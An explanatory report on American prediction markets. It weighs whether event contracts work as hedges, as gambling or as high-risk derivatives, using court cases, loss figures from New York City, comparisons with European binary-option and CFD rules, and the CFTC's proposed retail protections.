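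Small businesses fit the CFTC's description better. The research firm Four Pillars notes that insurance against lost business usually requires physical damage, so a ski shop can't claim for a winter without snow. Weather futures exist, but a small shop would need a futures account, cash for margin and enough business to meet the minimum contract size. *Kalshi partners with Blanket to help small businesses hedge against risk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an AI tool that takes a risk such as a hurricane or a rise in fuel prices and suggests Kalshi contracts that would pay out if it happened. Nicolas Hull, who runs small-business hedging at Kalshi, called it a "massive growth segment" but gave no figures.

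The known examples of businesses hedging with event contracts are small. Waterhouse VC's *The Missing Hedge Layer* (2026) describes a Los Angeles ice-cream shop, 28 Wishes, that loses about 20% of its sales when the temperature falls below 70°F. Its owners put about $20 a day into weather contracts and report profits of up to $1,500 a month. A hedge against cold weather should make money in cold months. If the contracts also make money in warm months, the owners are forecasting the weather well or getting lucky rather than insuring themselves.

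Investors could also hedge with event contracts. In *Public Opinion as an Option*, Bhaskara and Jerfy (2026) combined Bitcoin with Kalshi contracts on its price and found that an actively adjusted mixture beat simpler portfolios whether Bitcoin rose, fell or stayed flat. They tested only one contract for each condition, too few to show that the strategy would work again, and they warn that fees could erode the gains. Bitcoin owners can already hedge with ordinary futures and options.

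Nobody publishes hedgers' share of trading, but the known cases are a tiny part of the total. By Gouker's figures, Kalshi's volume in the third quarter of 2026 was about $568 billion at an annual rate. Game Point's $30 million is about 0.005% of that, and a hundred hedgers of that size would account for about 0.5%. These percentages somewhat understate hedgers' importance, because a hedger may buy once and hold while a speculator trades the same money many times.

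Other hedgers could be anonymous, so Four Pillars looked for them in the trading data. It compared weather and sports contracts in a sample of 1,265 Kalshi markets that settled between August 2025 and August 2026, and used corn futures as an example of an established hedging market. Open interest is the number of contracts that people hold at a given time.

| | Kalshi weather | Corn futures | Kalshi sports |
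|---|---|---|---|
| Daily trading divided by open interest | 0.210 | 0.266 | 0.315 |
| Open interest at the end divided by all trading | Above 0.5 | Not compared | 0.012 to 0.033 |
| Share of the contract's life before open interest reached half its peak (contracts of 3 to 45 days) | 47% | Not compared | 65% |

Weather traders took positions earlier than sports traders and seemed to hold them longer, as hedgers might. Four Pillars, which may hold assets related to its research, concludes that some of them probably are hedging. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because people trade sports contracts heavily during the game, and that alone would produce most of these differences. Holding to the end also isn't typical of traditional hedgers, since a farmer who hedges with corn futures usually closes the position before delivery. Somebody who buys a cheap weather contract for fun and forgets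 about it would look just like a hedger in these data.

*Do Prediction Markets Forecast Cryptocurrency Volatility?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in Kalshi's recession contract, which has low turnover and high open interest, and also suggests hedging as the explanation. Hedging is more plausible for a recession than for most subjects because a recession harms so many people, but the same objection applies.

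### Whether the speculators help the hedgers

Critics argue that most event contracts don't correspond to anyone's business risk. Gary Gensler, a former CFTC chair, said that sports bets are "very rarely, if ever, about hedging", and Dan Berkovitz, a former commissioner, said that commodity markets "are not for entertainment" (Burch, 2026, *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail?*). The coach's bonuses show that a sports contract can sometimes be a hedge, but almost everyone who trades a contract on a football game would otherwise have no money at stake on it.

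Supporters reply that ordinary futures markets also depend on speculators. A farmer who wants to sell wheat in advance may find no miller who wants the same amount on the same day, so a speculator takes the other side. The law that the CFTC enforces describes derivatives as a means of "managing and assuming price risks", and speculators often assume those risks. HedgeStreet's failure in 2007 supports this argument, because it offered households useful hedges but attracted too few people to trade against them.

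This reply shows that a market full of speculators can still be useful to hedgers, but not that speculation on one subject helps people hedge another. Trading on Sunday's game doesn't directly make shutdown contracts cheaper, for example. Mansour answers that "liquidity begets liquidity", and that customers who arrive for one subject move on to others. Trading outside sports has grown quickly, as he would predict, although some of that growth may have been in cryptocurrency.

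The large sports hedges were block trades, which two parties negotiate privately and then report to the exchange, so they didn't rely directly on ordinary speculators. Only financial institutions, insurers, funds and those with more than $10 million in assets can make them. The other side is usually a professional firm such as Susquehanna, which announced it could take on $500 million of World Cup risk. The firm may then reduce its own risk by trading with the public, but the hedger could have got much the same protection from a private agreement with an insurer.

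### How companies present the contracts

The founders of Kalshi describe it as the "New York Stock Exchange of events" in Cheeky Pint's *Creating prediction markets (and suing the CFTC)*. In 2025 Mansour, one of the founders, called prediction markets close to a "$100 billion a year asset class" and predicted that they would outgrow the stock market. His figure measures a year's trading, while the size of the stock market usually means the total value of all shares. The equivalent for event contracts is the money in open positions, which is much smaller.

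Brokers have adopted similar language. Clear Street, which serves hedge funds, called prediction markets a "regulated, fast-growing asset class" when it joined Kalshi's exchange, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clear Street Signs Up to Kalshi in Prediction Markets Push* (2026). Customers "trade" contracts and hold "positions", often in the same app as their shares. A contract pays the same amount wherever someone buys it, but a customer who sees it next to an index fund may reasonably assume the two are similar.

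Kalshi has also described itself in betting terms. Burch found advertisements that invited people to "bet on football legally" and called Kalshi "the first nationwide legal sports betting platform". Lauris Zminsky, who created the Blanket hedging tool, wrote in a 2025 essay that "if you strip away the branding, prediction markets are a game". He told Lichtenberg that he had since moved away from the essay and that it had nothing to do with Blanket.

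Some newer contracts are more closely connected to finance. In July 2026 Kalshi introduced 13 contracts on clinical drug trials and expanded its contracts on the cost of AI computing, according to Semafor's *Kalshi bets on Wall Street* (2026). A biotech investor or a company with large computing bills could use these to hedge. In October the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares and funds, allowed the exchange company Cboe to list $1 yes-or-no options on figures that 23 companies report (Tupikova, *SEC Approves Cboe Binary Options on 23 Companies' KPIs*, 2026). A shareholder who fears bad results could buy one as a hedge instead of selling the shares.

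### Financial firms' stakes

Several established financial companies have invested in the exchanges. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, invested billions of dollars in Polymarket, according to Burch. Tradeweb, which runs electronic markets for bonds, took a minority stake in Kalshi and uses its prices in products for institutions. In February 2026 the trading firm Jump was preparing to take stakes in both exchanges in return for making markets on them. CME Group, the largest American futures exchange company, and Interactive Brokers opened their own venues.

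These investments show that financial firms expect the business to last, but not that event contracts are worth owning. The firms bought shares in companies that collect fees, and those shares can earn a return whichever side of a contract wins. As of April 2026, Citadel Securities, IMC and Hudson River Trading had avoided even trading the contracts, partly because of unclear regulation and relatively low volumes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Event Bets Pose a Problem for Wall Street Firms Looking to Trade* (2026).

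### Funds that hold event contracts

In February 2026, the companies Roundhill, Bitwise and GraniteShares applied to sell exchange-traded funds (ETFs) that hold event contracts. ETF shares trade on a stock exchange, so customers could buy these funds in an ordinary brokerage or retirement account. Most ETFs hold many assets, but *Prediction Market ETFs* (Samuel, Schmirer and colleagues, 2026) explains that each of the first proposed funds would depend on a single result, such as a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election.

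If the Democrats lost, the fund would lose almost everything, keeping only a little money from its collateral. Many of the funds would then merge their shares into fewer, higher-priced ones and put the remaining money into a contract on the next election. An investor who wasn't paying attention could end up with a stake in the 2032 race. All the companies list "Catastrophic Loss Risk" as the first main risk. Roundhill also warned investors that the tax treatment is unsettled, and that conventional reasoning "would lean toward treatment as wagering contracts".

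In July a fourth company, Tidal, proposed two funds that would each hold a basket of contracts, one for sports and one for economic, climate and policy outcomes. A basket makes a total loss much less likely, but it doesn't raise the contracts' average return. Suppose a fund buys fairly priced, unrelated contracts at 50 cents and pays Kalshi's standard fee of 1.75 cents on each. Before the manager's fee, its chance of a profit is 50% with one contract, 38% with 100 and less than one in 4,000 with 10,000. Owning more shares makes an investor more likely to earn the stock market's average return, which has historically been positive, but with event contracts the average result is a loss equal to the fees unless the manager can pick underpriced contracts.

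The February applications would have taken effect automatically after 75 days. Shortly before that deadline, the SEC asked for more information and the companies postponed their launches. The SEC then invited public comments on "novel ETFs". Exchanges and fund companies urged it to apply its existing rules, while consumer groups opposed funds tied to sports or elections, according to Law360's *ETF Issuers Urge SEC To Focus On Risk Over Novelty*. The SEC had not decided by November 19, according to EconoTimes' *Eric Balchunas Says Prediction-Market ETF Review Remains Undecided* (2026). Balchunas, an ETF analyst at Bloomberg, thought approval looked more likely because the discussions focused more on how the funds would work than on whether they were ethical.

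## The case that they are gambling

Someone who thinks Green Bay will beat Detroit can bet $50 at a sportsbook or buy $50 of contracts on Kalshi. Either way, the customer receives a fixed sum if Green Bay wins and loses the $50 if it doesn't. State gaming regulators argue that these are the same transaction, and that calling one a contract doesn't change what the customer is doing.

The Ohio Attorney General (2026) argued to the CFTC in April, on behalf of 40 states and the District of Columbia, that prediction markets are gambling. Kalshi's customers can trade on who wins a game, by how much, how many points the teams score and how a single player performs. Sportsbooks take bets on all of these. Ohio law defines a bet as risking "a sum of money or thing of value on an uncertain occurrence", which covers a contract on a game. A federal law against internet gambling has a similar definition,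 but it exempts trades on exchanges that the CFTC regulates.

In 2026 a federal appeals judge, Ryan Nelson, asked a lawyer for Crypto.com how a sports bet at Caesars differs from one on a prediction market, according to The Nevada Independent's *Federal appeals court allows Nevada to ban Kalshi and other prediction markets*. A prediction market trader can name a price and wait for someone to accept it, and can sell before the game ends, though many sportsbooks also let customers cash out early. But these features change the terms of the bet more than its purpose, since few people buy a contract on Green Bay to offset money they would lose if Green Bay won.

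In November 2024, while defending Kalshi's election contracts in court, the company's lawyers wrote that sports contracts would be contrary to the "basic purpose" of a licensed exchange, which is to let people hedge economic risks. They wrote that people bet on games "for diversion or amusement". Kalshi began offering sports contracts about two months later.

Many of the critics have money at stake. The state lotteries' association, NASPL (2026), accuses prediction markets of concealing their "true identity" as gambling, but its members sell a competing product. The National Council on Problem Gambling, which has been neutral on legalized gambling since 1972, is harder to dismiss as a competitor. It also calls event contracts "functionally gambling", although, according to News From The States, Kalshi has agreed to give it $2 million over two years, to the dismay of the council's Nevada affiliate.

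The National Council on Problem Gambling's *CFTC Comment Submission* (2026) classes event contracts as gambling because the customer pays to take part, the result is uncertain, and the customer can win more than they paid. Every event contract meets this test, but so do shares and wheat futures. Gambling and the Law's *Why Kalshi Won't Pay Winners* concedes that all commodity markets fit the dictionary definition of gambling, and attributes their legality to acts of Congress. The council's test is therefore better at identifying products that might cause gambling problems than at separating gambling from finance.

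### The rules that exchanges avoid

States that allow sports betting attach conditions to it, and exchanges have adopted some of them voluntarily.

| | Example from state gambling law | What exchanges do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 21 in New Jersey, Nevada and New York | Usually 18, but Novig requires 21 |
| Self-exclusion | Ohio sportsbooks must block people on a state list | Kalshi has its own opt-out, and several exchanges plan a shared one |
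| Spending limits | Nevada bookmakers must let customers limit deposits | Kalshi lets customers set limits |
| Banned products | New Jersey bans bets on its own college teams | Kalshi offers college sports |
| Insiders | New Jersey bans bets by players, coaches and referees | Kalshi bans employees of the teams involved |
| Tax | States tax sportsbooks' revenue | Exchanges pay no state gambling tax |

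The attorneys general exaggerated when they wrote that prediction markets offer "none of these protections". But a company can drop a voluntary rule when it becomes inconvenient, and Kalshi's opt-out doesn't cover people who have only excluded themselves from sportsbooks. *Prediction Markets Say They're Different From Sportsbooks* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a soccer coach and a tax accountant who had barred themselves from sportsbooks and then relapsed on prediction markets. It isn't clear whether the exchanges' shared program will connect to the states' lists, so it may not help people like them.

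People aged 18 to 20 held about 51,000 of Kalshi's 484,000 individual accounts in New York City on November 1, 2026, according to city council findings quoted by Gouker. Kalshi's lawyers have told a court that the company would at least consider barring this group from sports contracts.

State rules also cover advertising. New York, for example, bans sportsbooks from advertising on college campuses. Until June 2026, Polymarket ran a program that included social media ads showing made-up profits on a mock trading site. Its representatives have acknowledged problems with the program.

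The National Council on Problem Gambling also wants the CFTC to ban ordinary customers from trading event contracts with borrowed money. Nineteen states stop sportsbooks from lending to customers, and six ban betting with credit cards, according to research the council commissioned in 2024. Kalshi collects the full stake in advance, so the council is mainly trying to prevent a future change.

State gambling taxes pay for education, youth programs and help for problem gamblers, as the Tax Policy Center's *CFTC Decision Could Affect Far More Than The Future Of Prediction Markets* explains. States lose this revenue only when prediction market customers have left a sportsbook or would otherwise have joined one. Texas loses no sports betting tax when a Texan trades on Kalshi, because Texas doesn't allow sports betting.

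Native American tribes have a separate objection, which doesn't depend on whether event contracts harm customers. A 1988 federal law lets tribes run casinos under agreements with states, called compacts, and many compacts give a tribe exclusive rights in return for a share of the revenue paid to the state. An exchange's app can reach customers on tribal land without any such agreement. The Indian Gaming Association's *2026 IGA Board Book* (2026) argues that this violates the tribes' exclusive right to regulate gaming there and deprives both tribes and states of income. TASIN, an association of Southern California tribes, describes that income as a vital source of funding for tribal governments.

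Sports leagues disagree about how to respond to sports contracts. The National Football League urged the CFTC in July 2026 to curb them, according to The Block's *Coalition of 44 state attorneys general says CFTC lacks authority*, while Major League Baseball has signed a partnership with Polymarket. Leagues worry about contracts on one player's statistics, since a player can deliberately perform badly without losing the game. New Jersey and Nevada require bookmakers to report suspicious betting, which gives investigators leads but doesn't prevent every scandal.

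### Evidence of harm

The best evidence of financial harm is about sportsbooks. After a Supreme Court decision in 2018, states legalized online sports betting at different times. *Gambling Away Stability* (Baker et al., 2024), which the attorneys general cite, uses transaction records to compare households in states that had just legalized it with those in states that hadn't yet. After legalization, households put less money into brokerage accounts. Those already short of money ran up more credit card debt and overdrew their bank accounts more often.

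Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio took a similar approach with credit records in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (2024). Average credit scores fell by about 0.3% in states that legalized sports betting, and bankruptcies rose substantially. The fall looks small partly because the average includes the many people who never bet.

Evidence on addiction is less conclusive. A commission set up by the journal *The Lancet Public Health* estimated in 2024 that gambling disorder could affect 8.9% of adults and 16.3% of adolescents who bet on sports. These figures come from surveys, which can't show how much of the disorder sports betting caused, because people who already have a gambling problem are more likely to take up sports betting.

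Some of the states' other evidence is weak. A 2022 survey by Ohio's casino regulator found that the share of residents with gambling problems, or at risk of them, had nearly quadrupled in a decade, but legal sports betting didn't begin in Ohio until 2023. Calls to the state's gambling hotline rose 55% that year, though some of the increase may have come from more people learning about the hotline.

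Much less is known about people who use prediction markets. In April 2026 the Associated Press found no substantive research on how the markets affect addiction to sports gambling. Marlene Warner, who runs a Massachusetts organization that works on problem gambling, said she couldn't tell whether the markets were more risky than other gambling, less risky or equally risky.

*LA therapists are seeing more young patients with gambling problems* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that therapists in Los Angeles blame Kalshi for an increase in young patients. *He was banned by betting sites, and filed for bankruptcy* (Allyn, 2026) reports that experts see the exchanges as a common place for gambling addicts to relapse. The customers in these accounts chased losses and hid their trading from their families, much as other problem gamblers do. But therapists meet only the people who seek help, so their reports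 can't show how common the problem is.

The New York City figures cover a whole population of customers, but they measure losses, not addiction. Customers aged 18 to 20 lost $8.9 million in the first ten months of 2026, or about $175 per account, compared with about $100 for older customers. An average of $175 could mean that most of them lost very little and a few lost their savings. Bloomberg's *Kalshi Claims ‘Extortion,’ Then Recants in Feud Over User Losses* (2026) reports that a stock analyst has argued that customers lose money faster on prediction markets than on gambling apps, but that Kalshi disputes the data.

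Some of the findings about sportsbooks probably apply to sports contracts, because people are betting on the same games on the same phones, but the size of the effect could be quite different. In Texas and California, the arrival of sports contracts resembled the legalization of sports betting. In states that already had online sportsbooks, some customers switched, and their losses on Kalshi may have replaced losses elsewhere. Kalshi launched its sports contracts across the country at once, so researchers can't compare early and late states as they did with sportsbooks. Court orders that remove the contracts from some states may eventually allow a similar comparison.

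An exchange's association with finance could make it riskier. The therapist Lin Sternlicht says in *Prediction markets have made betting easier than ever* (Garcia, 2026) that parents are less alarmed by prediction markets than by sports betting, and may be pleased that their child is following the news. Nevin Burmeister, who joined Kalshi two days after turning 18, put all his savings into his account because it paid interest. He lost more than $2,000 in six months, mostly on baseball.

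### Who is the house?

Kalshi's main reply is that "there is no house that wins when customers lose," as its spokeswoman, Elisabeth Diana, told the Associated Press. It argues that, unlike a sportsbook, it therefore has no reason to restrict winners or encourage losers.

Critics answer that a customer's opponent is often a professional trading firm. *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (Davis-Diver, 2026) argues that these firms are tougher opponents than a traditional house. Kalshi needs them because customers want a price at any hour on thousands of contracts, and it offers them benefits such as lower fees. The *Josephson v Kalshi complaint* (2025), a lawsuit on behalf of Illinois customers, alleges that the firms use "the same business model as the sportsbooks".

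Kalshi owns a trading firm, Kalshi Trading. A Massachusetts judge found that an affiliate of Kalshi places orders that ensure customers can always buy either Yes or No. That would make Kalshi the house, as in a casino, for at least some of its customers.

Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara replied that Kalshi Trading accounted for less than 6% of makers' sports volume in November 2025, got no preferential treatment and was "not profitable". O'Boyle (2025), in *Kalshi Co-Founder Says In-House Trading Arm ‘Not Profitable’*, calculated that 6% was about $310 million that month. He noted that Kalshi Trading's share may be higher in less active markets outside sports, and that the company describes it in filings as seeking a profit. Lopes Lara didn't say whether it lost money on its trades or only after paying salaries.

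Diana told NPR that a house has "monopoly pricing power", while the outside firms that act as market makers compete with each other. If one firm charges too much, another firm or an ordinary customer can offer a better price. This competition narrows the spread, but it doesn't make the customer as well informed as the firm. Institutions in New York City made about $340 million on Kalshi in 2026, according to a figure Gouker quotes, while individuals there lost $52.5 million.

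Kalshi is mostly right that it isn't a bookmaker, and its critics are right that many customers face a stronger opponent, but neither point settles whether the customers are gambling. Poker players bet against each other while the casino takes a cut, and racetracks pool their customers' bets and keep a percentage, yet both are gambling. The old election betting on Wall Street had no house either. New Jersey's definition of sports betting expressly includes "exchange wagering".

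### Inflation, elections and other subjects

The attorneys general directed their letter at sports contracts, where their argument is strongest. They say these contracts serve no hedging purpose, which is nearly true, with rare exceptions such as hedging a coach's bonus. The claim would be wrong about some other contracts. *I Got An Email From Kalshi Asking If I Wanted To Hedge* (Gouker, 2026) describes Adam Farr, who runs a property business in the ski town of Big Sky and bought contracts that pay out if the resort opens late. He would lose bookings in a late season whether or not he traded, so for him the contract works like insurance.

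Combinations, which pay out only if several events all happen, are closer to ordinary betting. A business might fear a late ski season or a rise in interest rates, but it rarely faces a loss that occurs only if five particular things all happen. Combinations also offer large payouts for small stakes, as lottery tickets do.

Gambling law may also cover contracts on events other than sports. Ohio's definition of a bet could include a contract on inflation, because an inflation figure is as much an "uncertain occurrence" as a football result. In *Ninth Circuit Rules in Favor of Nevada* (2026), the Nevada Gaming Control Board counts sports contracts and "certain other event contracts" as wagers, but it doesn't name the others. The Ninth Circuit allowed Nevada to act against Kalshi's sports contracts in August 2026 but sent the dispute over election contracts back to a lower court.

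The speed of a contract may affect the risk of addiction more than its subject does. The Lancet commission linked fast, continuous betting during games to a higher risk of harm. Some contracts on other subjects are just as fast, though one on next year's inflation gives a customer far fewer chances to chase a loss. Garcia reports that Samuel Sharkey, a 21-year-old with about $20,000 in savings, began by trading on the 2024 presidential election. When he lost, he tried to win the money back with contracts on the weather and on the price of Bitcoin at the end of the hour, and lost about $10,000 in five months. Safeguards that covered only sports would miss some of the riskiest products.

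## The case that they are high-risk derivatives and not investments

An event contract can be a lawful derivative and still be a poor place to keep savings. Derivatives move risk from one person to another, so someone who buys one with no risk to offset takes on a new risk. The finance researchers Charles Martineau, Vincent Grégoire and Nicolas Harvie make this case in *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), an interview for financial advisers in *Investments & Wealth Review*. Advisers' clients had begun asking about prediction markets along with cryptocurrency and meme stocks, which are shares that become popular through online jokes. The researchers accept that the CFTC treats event contracts as derivatives because people can hedge with them, and they conclude that prediction markets work more like a derivatives market than an investment.

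People who see prediction market contracts as high-risk derivatives tend to favor different remedies than the states that call them gambling. Those states want to license sellers, tax them or shut them out. Financial regulators usually leave a risky derivative on sale but restrict who can buy it, how much buyers can borrow and how firms can advertise it, though European regulators went further with one very similar product.

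### Why a basket of contracts earns nothing

Spreading money over many event contracts, as advisers recommend for shares, smooths the results but does not remove the average loss. The same is true of the basket funds that Tidal proposed.

Suppose someone divides money equally among n unrelated contracts. Each has an expected return of μ and a standard deviation of σ. For the whole basket:

expected return = μ, standard deviation = σ / √n

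Spreading money across more contracts doesn't change the expected return. A fairly priced 50-cent contract costs 51.75 cents with Kalshi's standard taker fee, so its expected return is −3.4%, with a standard deviation of about 97%. If the buyer divides the money equally among 100 different, independent contracts like this one, the standard deviation falls to 9.7%. With 10,000 it falls to about 1%, and a loss of about 3.4% becomes nearly certain.

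The loss also compounds. If the contracts settle weekly and the buyer puts everything into a new basket each time, $1,000 shrinks to about $167 in a year, before interest. An index fund with a 0.1% annual fee would charge about $1 on the same initial amount.

Stocks earn more than cash partly because nobody can diversify away a recession, and investors want to be paid for bearing that risk. A trader can diversify away the result of a football game, so nobody has a reason to pay him for bearing it. Recession contracts are a possible exception. If workers who fear for their jobs pay slightly too much for Yes, traders who take the No side earn a premium, much as an insurer does. But that premium comes from the workers, and the No traders lose their money in a recession, when any stocks they own are probably falling too. The premium would also depend on hedgers being a large part of the market,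 and known hedgers are a tiny part.

A skilled trader can still make money. In a study of Polymarket, the biggest winners mostly acted as market makers, as did the biggest losers. Market makers quote prices all day, and their income is more like the profit of a small business than a return on savings. A client can't earn it by buying contracts and waiting.

### Binary options and contracts for difference

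In the 2010s, online brokers sold Europeans two products that raise similar problems to prediction markets. A binary option pays a fixed sum if, say, the price of gold is above a set level at a set time, which could be minutes away. A contract for difference (CFD) pays the change in the price of something the customer doesn't own, usually with a lot of borrowing built in.

| | Binary option | CFD | Event contract on a US exchange |
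|---|---|---|---|
| What it pays | A fixed sum or nothing | The change in a price | $1 or nothing |
| Usual other side | The firm that sold it | The firm that sold it | Another member of the exchange |
| Most a buyer can lose | The stake | More than the deposit, before the 2018 rules | The stake and the fee |
| Sale to the public | Banned in the EU in 2018 and in Britain in 2019 | Restricted in both | Allowed, though states dispute sports contracts |

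Borrowing is the main danger of a CFD. A customer who deposits $1,000 with leverage of 30 to 1 holds a $30,000 position. A 3.3% fall wipes out the deposit, and before 2018 a larger fall could leave the customer in debt to the firm.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) collected figures from several countries showing that 74% to 89% of retail CFD accounts lost money, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per customer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had found that 82% of customers in a sample lost money on CFDs. ESMA also reported consistent losses on binary options. Australia's regulator, which banned binary options in 2021, found that about 80% of retail customers lost money on them.

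ESMA banned the sale of binary options to the public from July 2018. A month later it restricted CFDs:

- It capped leverage at between 30 to 1, for major currencies, and 2 to 1, for cryptocurrencies.
- Firms had to start closing a customer's positions when the money behind them fell to half the required amount.
- Customers could no longer lose more than they had in the account.
- Firms could not offer bonuses for trading.
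- Each firm had to publish the percentage of its own retail accounts that lost money.

National regulators then made similar rules permanent. The FCA estimated that its own ban on binary options, which began in April 2019, would save customers up to £17 million a year. Christopher Woolard, one of its executive directors, called the options "gambling products dressed up as financial instruments".

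ESMA objected to binary options partly because of the firms that sold them. A firm that took the other side of the trade gained when its customer lost, and it set the payout so that the customer lost on average. An exchange doesn't gain from its customers' losses unless an affiliate trades against them, and the average loss built into the trade is smaller. Suppose a firm takes a $100 stake on an even chance and pays back $180 if the customer is right. The customer loses 10% on average, about three times as much as a taker buying a fairly priced 50-cent contract on Kalshi.

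Winners were also more common among the Polymarket users studied, at about 40%, than among the CFD accounts, at no more than 26%. But the share of winners is a poor guide to returns on a contract that pays all or nothing. Someone who pays 92 cents for contracts that win 90% of the time will usually profit on most of them but lose money in the long run.

Some event contracts are now almost identical to the banned binary options. Coinbase filed to list 15-minute contracts in December 2026, according to CoinLab's *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule* (2026). A contract on whether Bitcoin will be higher in 15 minutes serves the same purpose as a binary option, although customers trade it at prices set in an open market.

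### Whether the European rules apply

The European bans don't affect an American exchange that serves only Americans. For customers in Europe, whether the bans apply depends on the event. ESMA defined a binary option as a cash-settled derivative that pays either a fixed amount or nothing depending on a condition, and it included options traded on exchanges. An event contract fits that description if it counts as a derivative. EU law has a list of what a derivative can be based on, which includes shares, currencies, interest rates, commodities, the weather, inflation and other official economic statistics, but not football games or elections.

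A contract on April's inflation figure would therefore probably be a banned binary option if a firm sold it to the public in Paris, while a contract on a football game would fall under gambling law. Oddly, financial regulators ban the contracts with the best claim to be useful financial products, while those that look most like bets are legal with a betting license. Since 2000, Betfair has run an exchange in Britain where customers bet against each other. France's gambling regulator looked into Polymarket in 2024, and Polymarket then stopped French customers from trading.

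When ESMA renewed its ban later in 2018, it exempted options that lasted at least 90 days and had an approved prospectus, provided that the firm earned only disclosed fees and could not profit from the customer's losses. An exchange contract that takes months to settle meets some of these conditions. The exemption suggests that the regulators objected less to the all-or-nothing payout than to fast trading and to firms that profited from their customers' losses.

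### What protects an American customer

Americans who buy event contracts already have the protection that CFD customers most needed, because they pay the full price in advance and can't lose more than that plus fees. The clearinghouse keeps their money separate from the company's own, and the exchange must police its market for manipulation.

Event contracts lack other protections that come with shares, even when a customer buys both in the same app. A stockbroker who recommends a share must act in the customer's best interest, but that rule covers only securities. SIPC, the fund that compensates customers when a stockbroker fails, doesn't cover event contracts either.

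Customers who trade directly on an exchange may not have a broker. In the traditional futures market, a broker called a futures commission merchant stands between the customer and the clearinghouse, the company that holds the money and settles the trades. With direct clearing, the customer is a member of the clearinghouse. Staff at the CFTC (2025) acknowledged in a request for public comment that this leaves a gap, because brokers usually check customers' identities, protect their funds and have to follow rules against abusive selling. Caroline Pham, then the agency's acting chair, described an "exponential increase" in direct clearing by retail traders, according to the release published by Mondo Visione.

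The CFTC has so far set conditions for direct retail clearing one company at a time. On December 3, 2026, it proposed general rules, which Cryptured's *CFTC proposes rules for direct retail derivatives clearing* (2026) describes. Every retail customer would have to trade through a registered broker, who would open the account and provide a risk warning before the first position cleared. The clearinghouse would still hold the money and would need enough to cover the largest possible loss on each position. It could not lend to these customers or use one customer's money to cover another's losses.

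The proposal would also restrict marketing. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) lists limits on "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style displays of odds, credit-card deposits and paid influencers who don't disclose that they are paid. According to *CFTC Proposes Marketing and Incentive Rules for Exchanges* (Tupikova, 2026), exchanges would be liable for marketing by third parties, which would make it harder for a company to blame an influencer for a misleading advertisement.

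CoinLab points out that the agency's press release doesn't mention prediction markets. Its chairman, Michael Selig, linked the proposal to the growth of small contracts of all kinds. The proposal isn't in force yet, and the public will have 60 days to comment once it appears in the Federal Register. The next day, the CFTC approved a separate rule on which events exchanges can offer contracts on.

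The broker requirement may achieve less than it seems to, because a broker owned by an exchange has little reason to discourage customers from trading there. CFTC staff noted in 2025 that a broker can belong to the same group as the clearinghouse. In July 2026 the agency proposed rules on conflicts of interest where exchanges, clearinghouses, brokers and trading firms have a common owner, as Davis Polk's *Vertical integrity* explains. In guidance on incentive programs under existing law, its staff also warned that an exchange has a financial reason to offer better terms to a market maker it owns, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope*.

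A risk warning is more useful if it includes figures on how traders have done. The CFTC already requires dealers that sell foreign exchange trading to the public to disclose what percentage of their accounts made a profit in each recent quarter. A similar rule for event contracts would cost exchanges little, because they already have each account's results. They could also report the average loss, since the percentage of profitable accounts can mislead when given alone.

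Traders on prediction markets could still gain access to borrowed money. PolicyRisk's *CFTC Seeks Ideas on Regulating Bets in Prediction Markets Nationwide* reports that in March 2026 the CFTC asked whether these markets should offer trading on margin (with partly borrowed money) and whether the rules should differ for retail customers. The December proposal would prevent a clearinghouse from lending to its direct customers, but Cryptured notes that the proposal would not by itself stop the clearinghouse from handling margined trades through brokers.

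Margin would be more dangerous with event contracts than with most derivatives. The European rule that forces firms to close losing CFD positions works best when prices move gradually. An event contract can fall from 50 cents to almost nothing the moment a court announces a verdict, before anyone can sell. A customer who put down $10 and borrowed $40 to buy 100 contracts at 50 cents would then owe $40.

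### The New York City investigation

In August 2026, the New York City Council began investigating how prediction markets advertise. Its speaker, Julie Menin, wrote to Kalshi, Polymarket, Coinbase and Gemini Titan (Gil, 2026, *New York City Council Opens Investigation Into Prediction Markets*). She was particularly concerned about marketing that targets young people.

In preliminary findings from November 24, investigators reported that Polymarket ran advertisements with made-up profits. They also found that the companies use gambling marketing techniques that researchers have linked to more betting. Kalshi itself supplied the unusually detailed figures on losses in the council's release, which Gouker quotes at length.

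| Kalshi accounts of individuals in New York City | Aged 18 to 20 | Aged 21 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts on November 1, 2026 | 51,000 | 433,000 |
| Net losses, January 1 to November 1, 2026 | $8.9 million | $43.6 million |
| Average contracts traded per day, November 2025 to November 2026 | 1.3 million | About 30 million |

The youngest customers held 10.5% of the accounts and took 17% of the losses, but did only about 4% of the trading. That works out to a loss of roughly 2.3 cents per contract, nearly five times as much as older customers lost. They may choose worse contracts or pay more to trade. But the older group probably includes some very active, skilled traders who add a lot of volume and few losses, so the typical 30-year-old may not do much better than the typical 19-year-old.

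The gap between individuals and institutions is larger. Mansour said in August that New Yorkers had won $200 million on Kalshi and that this would never have been possible at a sportsbook. That could well be true of the city as a whole, because its institutions gained over six times as much as its individual customers lost. The institutions must have won most of their money from people elsewhere, so individual customers across the country probably did worse than New York's figures suggest.

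By December 3, a Manhattan judge had temporarily barred New Yorkers under 21 from betting on sports on Kalshi, going further than the company's own October measures, as Ramsay (2026) reported in *Early Addition*. A hearing on the state attorney general's request for a preliminary injunction against Kalshi is due on January 8, 2027. The New York City Council has proposed bills on advertising disclosures, addiction awareness and research into harm from trading, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Proposes Measures to Protect Prediction Market Users*.

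### The case for leaving adults alone

Adults spend money on concerts, restaurants and poker nights without expecting a return. On one view, it doesn't matter that event contracts aren't investments either, as long as customers enjoy them and can afford them. The New York figures give this view some support. Customers aged 21 and over lost an average of about $100 per account in ten months, or $10 a month, which is less than many streaming subscriptions cost. The average hides some ruinous losses, but average spending on alcohol hides ruinous cases too.

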